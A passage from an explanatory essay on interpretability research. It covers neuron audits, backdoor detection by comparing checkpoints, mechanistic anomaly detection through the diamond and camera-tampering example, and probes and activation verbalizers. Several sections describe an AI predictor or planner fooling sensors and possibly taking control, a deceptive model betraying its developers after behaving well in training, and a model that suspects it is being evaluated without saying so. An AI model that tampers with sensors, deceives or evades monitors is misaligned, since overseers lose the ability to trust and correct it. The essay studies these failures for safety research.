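But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections, and ARC can't match most of the trained units to units in its own design. ARC also can't use what it knows about the trained network to produce an accuracy estimate competitive with sampling, and would consider doing so a major research breakthrough. Its methods do beat sampling on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights. So this kind of estimate is easier for random networks than for trained ones, the reverse of the pattern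 in 3-SAT.

This is evidence that training can produce networks that are hard to explain, but it is weak evidence that explaining them is infeasible, because it shows only that a few researchers haven't yet met a demanding standard. ARC argues that because language models can easily do these tasks, fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding the small networks first. That doesn't quite follow, because a large model might do the same task in a more orderly way than a network with only 16 hidden units.

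### Neurons with one job

Evidence on the other side comes from individual neurons in large language models. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier fired for both cats' faces and car fronts. The usual explanation was **superposition**, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If so, researchers must train a second model to separate the concepts before studying them.

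In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early. The essay reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% made no sense yet. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

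Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron expands what it detects. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated strings.

The 90% figure depends on two judgement calls: how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it, and what counts as one job. The audit tool also makes mistakes. It attributed unrelated jobs to a neuron for the *Titanic*, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata therefore treats the number as a rough guide.

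Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested similar claims on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks in each forward pass raised its average prediction error (loss) by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Some neurons still had several unrelated roles.

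In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and how neurons affect the model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. The researchers translated these contributions into words, then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

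One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The mixture looks arbitrary if you consider only when the neuron fires, and an earlier automated description based on that didn't mention John.

These findings make it unlikely that ordinary trained networks closely resemble obfuscated circuits. The intermediate values in an obfuscated circuit are supposed to look meaningless, so a short phrase about Colorado or the *Titanic* should not predict them.

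### From neurons to a computation

We can understand every part of a network without understanding the whole. Each gate in an obfuscated circuit is easy to read, since it is only an AND or an OR, and the theorem still holds. We learn much more from a neuron with a description such as "Colorado" than from a gate, but we still need to know how the neuron combines with the others. ARC could read five units of its 432-parameter network but couldn't explain the network's accuracy.

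Removing weak activations still leaves many possible combinations. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 neurons in each layer for each token. Two such layers have 320 × 320 = 102,400 possible links between them. Many of these will be negligible, but researchers still have to determine which ones.

The number of neurons needed per token also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token when its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. Anyone decoding the largest model therefore has to follow far more neurons at each token, even if each one is easy to interpret.

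Some behaviours depend on a small set of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They also found small sets that carry the separate steps of a question such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?", where the model has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The model's reasoning is readable in this case, though the researchers chose the question knowing what the steps should be. Facts can be spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

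Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one token in a billion, switching off weak activations might destroy the mechanism responsible or leave it intact, and the average loss would barely change either way. In response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. A description that predicts a neuron's firing on ordinary text may not hold on the unusual text that matters most for that purpose.

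A plausible description can even be an illusion. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour on new text are less likely to be wrong in this way than descriptions that only sound right.

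### Watching a network form

The formal results involve a secret that somebody knows. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, and whoever obfuscated a program had a plainer version first, but the defender gets only the finished circuit. A company that trains its own model has more information than this defender, because it chose the starting weights and the data. It can also save the weights at every step, or regenerate them by training again with the same random choices.

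This access would expose many planted secrets. The first section described a network that misbehaves when its prompt contains a secret password. If the network learned this behaviour from examples, the password is probably in the training data, where the company can look for it. If a saboteur edited the weights by hand, repeating the training run would produce different weights from the point of the edit onward.

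Comparing two stages of training already helps auditors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had received extra training to give them hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Comparing each neuron before and after the extra training helped an auditor find these behaviours. This method requires access to the model from before the extra training.

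Learned structure may have no hidden information that would make it easy to decode. Gradient descent doesn't derive a network from a simpler original, so the training record contains only successive values of the weights, with no explanation of them. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained for a million steps, the record would contain 7 × 10¹⁶ weights. Someone would still have to work out how each change affected the computation. ARC's plan depends on automating this work, which ARC doesn't yet know how to do.

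Still, the training record could make the job easier, because each step changes the network only slightly. For example, Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron is puzzling in the finished network but makes sense to someone who watched it develop from "iy".

Training can also hide knowledge unintentionally. In the same study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to conceal the knowledge rather than remove it, some through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. This may be because suppressing an answer takes a smaller change to the network than erasing the knowledge behind it. But the concealment was far weaker than cryptographic obfuscation, since looking at individual neurons helped reveal how it worked.

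Training seems unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation by accident, though no theorem rules it out. Known obfuscation methods make a program require enormously more computation, and a network has a fixed number of weights, which are needed for making good predictions.

Outside auditors and customers get none of these benefits unless the developer shares the training record.

### Explanatory optimism

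A network that nobody has explained might still have an explanation that people could understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the term **principle of explanatory optimism** for the view that people can understand networks that generalise, meaning networks that have learned patterns that also work on new inputs rather than memorised their training data. Under the strong form, people can understand everything important to such a network's behaviour, provided the network belongs to a suitable class. Under the weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour.

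Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of the class to later work. They say the field depends on the principle but give no argument that it is true. They think that if even the weak form is false, researchers who want to explain networks to people should consider changing direction.

An explanation counts as "understandable" here even if the reader needs notes, tools and plenty of time. It should also be relatively short, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest means that its length grows more slowly than the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of input examples. This limit still allows very long explanations. If a network with n parameters needed an explanation of n⁰·⁹ words, a 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 6 billion words, which would take about 44 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute.

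The principle would fail if models relied heavily on **alien concepts**, meaning ones that matter to a model's computation but that no explanation could convey to a person. A concept can be unfamiliar without being alien. For example, a chess program might judge positions by an idea that no grandmaster has had but that grandmasters could learn from good examples.

It is hard to see how anyone would show that a concept is alien, because researchers who fail to explain something can't easily tell whether no explanation exists or they just haven't found it. Either could be true of the 11 unread units in ARC's network. In a language model, alien concepts might be among the 2–4% of poles that made no sense to Cammarata. They might also be spread across many neurons, where an audit of single neurons would miss them. The high share of neurons with a describable function is some evidence for the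 weak form, but it can't rule out a few alien concepts that matter a lot.

Explanations that grow as fast as the models do would be a more testable warning sign. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many neurons per token, so the neuron count grows more slowly than the model, as the principle requires. But this count covers one token at a time, and a full explanation has to cover every token the model might process.

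Even the strong form wouldn't refute the infeasibility claim, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi assert only that a good explanation exists and accept that finding it might take a great deal of computation. Similarly, a solvable 3-SAT problem has a short solution that is easy to check but can be intractable to find. ARC makes nearly the opposite bet, that explanations are feasible to find even if nobody can read them.

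Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how networks compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of unwanted behaviour and the worry that written reasoning will become less informative. These are reasons to want results soon, and they don't settle whether full understanding is possible.

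## Can two mechanisms always be told apart efficiently?

A monitor might not need a full understanding of a model if it could tell whether the model produced each output for the usual reason. It would only have to notice when the reason was different, without describing either one. ARC calls this task **mechanistic anomaly detection**. Christiano has asked whether, when a model can reach the same output for two quite different reasons, there must always be an efficient test that shows which one was at work on a given input.

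### Good pictures for two reasons

The question comes from the diamond example in the first section, where a predictor may forecast good camera pictures either because the diamond is safe or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes treating the first reason as normal and checking whether that reason also explains the predicted pictures for each new plan.

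Suppose a planner tries out many possible actions on this predictor and picks one that leads to good pictures. If fooling the cameras is easier than guarding the diamond, the planner will often pick an action that fools them. Christiano worries that developers could keep improving their measurements and getting good results for a long time, until an AI system abruptly took control.

ARC hopes that tampering works by a different mechanism inside the predictor. Pictures of a real room agree because all the cameras record the same room, while faked pictures agree because someone designed them to. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Christiano, ARC, December 2022) describes the "plan A" that follows from this. The plan relies on the conjecture that, for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, some efficient test can separate them.

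### A composite number that passes for prime

Christiano's hardest example comes from number theory. The **Fermat test** checks whether a number n is prime. You pick a smaller number a, called the base, raise it to the power n, divide by n, and see whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass. For example, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. But 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime. 15 does pass with some bases (4¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 4), but an ordinary composite number will almost always fail if you try a few more.

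561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes the test for every base a. If a prime p doesn't divide a, aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponent p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both a⁵⁶¹ and a leave a remainder of 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

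Composite numbers that pass for every base are called **Carmichael numbers**. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, so p − 1 and n − 1 are the same number. A Carmichael number produces the same output for a quite different reason, a coincidence among its several prime factors.

The **Miller-Rabin test** can separate them. It uses the fact that when n is prime, only two remainders have a square that leaves a remainder of 1, namely 1 and n − 1 (which acts as −1). For n = 561, we can start with 2³⁵ and keep squaring:

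| Power | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. But 67² also leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 is not prime. This follows from 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, because if 561 were prime, it would have to divide 66 or 68, and it is larger than both.

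A computer normally calculates 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring, which produces the remainders 67 and 1 along the way. Someone who recorded every intermediate value of the Fermat test would therefore have evidence that 561 is not prime, but would need to know the fact about square roots to recognise it. Training might likewise produce a system that uses the Fermat test, with no way to get from that test to Miller-Rabin. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before they found Miller-Rabin.

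### A 20% chance

Christiano gave two reasons to believe the conjecture. He thought it would be odd for a circuit to contain a hidden structure that affects its behaviour but that no efficient method can detect. He also knew of no counterexample, which would be a function that can output 1 for two clearly distinct reasons that no known efficient test can separate. Primality comes closest, but good tests for it exist.

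He still thought the conjecture was probably false. It covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, physical systems and neural networks, and he had never seen a statement like it. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms", because it is hard to look for exceptions to a vague claim.

Some computations also depend on a structure without making it explicit. Suppose 100 wedding guests will each accept only some of 100 seats. We can make a grid with a random number for each acceptable pairing of guest and seat, and a zero everywhere else. If the determinant of this grid isn't zero, there is a way to give every guest an acceptable seat. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but you can't read off who sits where from the result.

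In 2022, Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. ARC has made little visible progress on the question since. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, "mostly on the back burner", and states that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, not only on the observations. He writes that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. The post doesn't update the 20% estimate.

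### A test that exists and a test that someone can find

A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post pointed out that its requirement could mean either that an efficient test exists or that someone can efficiently work out the test from the model. An inspector needs the second, because they can't use a test that nobody can find.

With obfuscated circuits, an efficient test for telling two mechanisms apart can exist but be infeasible to find. In the impossibility theorem of Christiano and colleagues, the backdoored circuit gives an altered answer on a single trigger, so comparing the input with the trigger is an efficient test. The attacker could write this test in one line of code, but a defender who has only the circuit can't feasibly work it out. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the conjecture that an efficient test always exists.

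Christiano agreed that the second demand is implausible as stated, and gave obfuscated circuits as an example. He preferred a version in which the inspector also receives advice that is about as easy to learn as the model. He argued, as he did for explanations in general, that if training can find an obfuscated circuit, it can also find the plain version.

Primality is a difficult case for this version too. Christiano would like to describe a stronger test as a short edit to the Fermat test, such as randomising certain parts of it. He thought this most plausible for a test that replaces the base a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, n divides every coefficient of (a + X)ⁿ except the first and last. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 is composite. But an automatic method for finding such edits would have to rediscover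 something that mathematicians didn't know until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to tell two learned mechanisms apart in practice. They trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The faulty rule is sometimes right, so the two mechanisms sometimes give the same answer. The researchers built detectors using only easy questions that the models answered without the faulty rule. The detectors then had to flag uses of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

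On questions where both mechanisms gave the same answer, the best of these detectors had an average AUROC of 86% for Mistral 7B and 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. But on questions about city populations and the sentiment of a text, the average detector for Llama did about as well as guessing, even though Llama had learned to use both mechanisms.

Anyone with the list of 32 names could separate the two mechanisms almost perfectly, so these failures aren't counterexamples to the conjecture. They show that standard detectors can miss a distinction even when a trivial test for it exists. The successes are hard to interpret, since a detector might be responding to the names and not to the mechanism. Detection was easier on most tasks when the prompts used only "Alice" and "Bob".

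Telling two mechanisms apart is difficult partly because researchers don't yet have a good way to isolate either one. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a leading family of methods for breaking networks into parts can identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms, because the mechanisms are in the weights.

### What fails if there is no test

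If no efficient test for tampering exists, better training can't produce one. Developers could reward a model for honest answers about the diamond, but it couldn't learn to give them, because no feasible computation produces the right answers. However well interpretability researchers understood the predictor in general, they would also have no feasible way to tell why it predicts good pictures for a particular plan.

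Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, wouldn't help if the best plans come from a predictor like this, because the debaters couldn't separate the two mechanisms either. Christiano thinks the result might be a less capable AI system rather than one that tampers. That would be safer, but a company that accepted the weaker system could lose out to a competitor that didn't.

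If the conjecture had a counterexample, tampering might still be detectable, since the counterexample could come from an obscure area of mathematics. But researchers couldn't conclude that tampering is detectable just because it is a distinct mechanism. They would have to find a more specific property of tampering that makes it detectable.

### Does the model know?

One reply is that a predictor in this situation doesn't "know" whether anyone has tampered with the cameras, so it isn't hiding anything. Christiano partly agrees and calls the situation extremely weird, but he objects that the AI system could still disempower humanity, whatever we call the failure.

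A search can exploit a difference that nothing in the system represents. Suppose you ask a program that relies on the Fermat test to find a prime from 558 to 562. There isn't one, so the program returns 561, a Carmichael number, which is a composite number that passes the test. Nothing in the program represents Carmichael numbers or an intent to deceive. Carmichael numbers are also rare, with 43 below a million compared with 78,498 primes, so a random number that passes the test is almost certainly prime. The program finds one only because your request excluded all the primes. Similarly, a planner may end up tampering if it has to produce good pictures when it can't protect the diamond.

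The reply is more convincing for real cameras than for prime numbers. Christiano suggests that primality may be a special case because it has little internal structure and is more like a raw fact. The diamond example assumes that a model has to represent the tampering to predict the pictures, and a monitor might detect that representation. But detection isn't guaranteed, because the model might not compute the tampering as a separate step.

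### Coping without a test

Christiano offered three fallbacks. The most direct is to make tampering harder than doing the job properly. Developers could install many sensors and study how an attacker might fool them, with help from other AI systems. They could also be very cautious and reject any plan whose records look suspicious. But if all the recordings end up in one data centre, an AI system that controlled it could alter them all. Christiano also finds it frightening to imagine a world where the most capable AI systems "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them.

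Another option is to make the sensors just strong enough that a plan is very unlikely to fool them by accident. Suppose a random plan has a 1 in 100 chance of fooling each of ten cameras, independently. It would fool all ten about once in 10²⁰ tries, so a search through a trillion random plans would almost certainly not find one that does. If a planner finds such a plan, it was probably aiming to fool the cameras. A monitor might be able to detect that aim in the planner even if it can't detect tampering in the predictor. Christiano thinks the main difficulty is that a planner might be able to propose successful plans without distinguishing real success from fooling the cameras.

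A planner could also build another AI system to tamper with the cameras. If that system has to tamper deliberately, a monitor might be able to detect that intent in it. But in a 2026 comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher acknowledged that ARC's approach offers no guarantee about AI systems that an aligned system builds.

The third fallback is to assume that the model knows what it is doing and then check that assumption. Researchers would need a formal definition of knowledge, a method that detects any tampering the model knows about, and evidence that the model understands its situation well enough. For example, they could track how hard it is to get honest answers from the model about what is happening and treat rising difficulty as a warning.

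Even a perfect test for unusual mechanisms would raise false alarms, because harmless events can also have unusual causes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a former ARC researcher imagines a robber who attacks the vault with nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples. The AI guard defeats them with its own nanobots. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a different reason than in the training examples, so the monitor would probably flag it. The researcher suspects that even a new type of drill could cause a false alarm.

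ARC's proposed solution uses the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If you delete half the steps of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. If you do the same to a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows that it is gone. A monitor could therefore delete steps from a plan and check whether the predicted pictures ever disagree.

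The former researcher considers this clever but sees several problems with it. Nobody knows how to do it for plans that people can't read. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion possible subsets, though an efficient search might not need to try them all. The method might miss a plan to hire someone else to tamper, because half of that plan may lead to no tampering. It could also flag an honest guard that stops a robber from tampering with the cameras, since deleting half of the guard's actions would leave some cameras unprotected.

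There may be no second mechanism to find when a deceptive model turns on its developers. If the model behaved well during training only because doing so helped it gain power, it may betray them later for the same reason.

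## Does a decoder read the reasoning or redo it?

A decoder can give a correct answer that the model never worked out. Suppose a language model has to decide which of two numbers, 6 and 7, is larger, and two of its activations hold the numbers. Someone trains a decoder to report their product. A linear probe can't learn this, because no weighted sum of two numbers equals their product for every pair. But a decoder with two hidden units that square their inputs can use the identity

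ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4,

which gives (169 − 1)/4 = 42. This decoder is right for every pair of numbers, so anyone who trusted its perfect score would conclude that the model had multiplied 6 by 7.

A strong decoder can do the reasoning itself. Allowing only linear probes prevents this, but they can miss reasoning that took place. If the model had multiplied the numbers and stored the result in a complicated form, a linear probe might find nothing.

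A decoder that does its own reasoning is acceptable in a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. It is a serious problem when the question is about the model itself, such as whether the model believed its own answer. A strong decoder could combine facts in the activations, work out that the answer is false, and report that the model lied when it had made an honest mistake.

### Random labels as a control

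Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they trained the same kinds of probe on a **control task**, in which every word has a random but fixed tag. For example, "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appears. ELMo's training did not include these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word.

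They call the difference between the two accuracies **selectivity**.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe can learn almost any set of tags, so its high score on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe does about as well on the real tags with much less capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer just because it makes the word easier to identify.

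In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe that reads the answer and one that learns the task. They argue that if the goal is to measure how much information the activations contain, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They are right about total information, but measuring it doesn't show whether the model worked something out or a decoder could work it out from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction", which the concept of usable information provides.

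Selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone, because how well a probe memorises a control task's random tags depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise each word's label needs more bits, even if it ends up as accurate as one that doesn't.

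### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. In **causal abstraction**, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

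In the sentence "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other person. If we change the giver's position from "second" to "first", the algorithm outputs "Kristi". If the network uses the same algorithm, copying the activations that represent this position from a sentence in which the first person gives should make it output "Kristi" too. Researchers score a proposed match between the network and an algorithm by how often their outputs agree after such swaps.

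They first have to decide which part of the activations corresponds to the intermediate value. An **alignment map** converts the activations into new coordinates, the researchers swap some of those coordinates, and the map converts the result back. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

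- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's intermediate values.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition is injectivity, meaning that different inputs produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for standard transformers. A map of unlimited power can therefore do the reasoning itself, as the decoder that multiplies does. It can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and output activations that make the network do the same.

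The theorem doesn't limit the size of the map or guarantee that anyone can learn it from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a task like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their non-linear maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm even for models with random weights, which can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps approached that level of agreement only by the end of training, and their results followed the model's own performance much more closely.

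A match can still be informative, because even non-linear maps sometimes fail. They failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in their training data. In a separate task of judging whether pairs of inputs were equal, they agreed only about half the time with an algorithm that starts by copying its first input. Sutter and colleagues think the maps used in that task were too small.

A match is therefore more convincing if the map is simple and works on new material. But nobody has a principled rule for how simple the map must be, which is why Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity case by case.

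### Turning activations into text

Verbalizers are among the most powerful decoders, because each one is a language model with its own knowledge and reasoning ability. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one kind, which receives activations in reserved slots in its prompt and answers a question about them. Its developers train it on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the target model had received. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that these oracles' answers are often vague or made up. The oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle might recover the original text from the activations and answer from that text.

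Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together:

1. They run the target model on some text and record its activations, h, at one token in one layer.
2. They put h into the verbalizer's prompt, in a slot where a word would normally go. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
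3. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a list of numbers, ĥ, as its estimate of h. It starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced h.
4. They measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer write more descriptions like the ones that led to small errors.

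They report the result as the **fraction of variance explained**:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average of the activations over many texts, and E means an average over examples. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing h̄, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

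This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could use "teapot" to stand for a rabbit, and the reconstruction would be just as good. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also add a penalty that keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far during later training.

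These measures keep the text readable, but they don't reward accuracy. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Similarly, a passport number identifies a traveller without describing them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have evidence that the descriptions are informative. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the models don't seem to rely much on a private code. Training also improved performance on five tests where the researchers could anticipate what the activations should contain. But some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that could read the original text would also probably do well on all five.

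A harder test is whether the descriptions reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being evaluated. Nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, so the researchers changed things that should raise or lower it. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the idea of an evaluation, the descriptions mentioned one more often, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic never increased the mentions. In seven of the 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that the model was aware of being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts, even though it never wrote about it. These results support a link between the descriptions and the model's suspicion, but they don't establish how strong the suspicion is.

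The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tends to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. All these findings concern claims about the input text, which anyone can look up. They may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking, which a monitor would need.

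A better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that results on all their auditing tests improved early in training, but some got worse as training continued. Their changes to the method reduced the number of false claims. The method can also use activations from several layers and positions.

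Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the verbalizer's reward. Suppose one description fits activations that are equally likely to be 1 or −1, and another fits activations spread around 0 in a bell curve with the same variance. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same average error, so the usual reward is the same for both descriptions. Their method instead models the distribution of activations that fit each description. In tests on three families of open models, this curbed the growth in false claims and kept the gains in usefulness.

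### Withholding the activations

If a verbalizer reads the activations, it should do worse without them. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six sets of questions from earlier work. The questions were about a country's currency, a food's country of origin, an athlete's position, an athlete's sport, the company behind a product and the constellation that contains a star. In the title, "privileged" means available only by looking inside the target model.

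One study tested two verbalizers, one trained to answer questions about activations and one that needs no training. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model answered the question from the original text, without the activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbalizer | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, text only | 64% | 68% |

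On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had another model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. Its accuracy mostly matched the verbalizers'. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and relying on its own knowledge.

Next they made the target model's knowledge differ from the verbalizer's by training target models on biographies of invented people. In the first set, details such as country and favourite food fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. The trained verbalizer named the right country for 72% of the people whose details Llama had learned, but the text-only model got 36% without having learned anything about them. In the second set, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. Accuracy was low for most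 details, and the verbalizers' answers fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target model had learned. In the third set, both the names and the details were made up, and neither verbalizer got any answers right.

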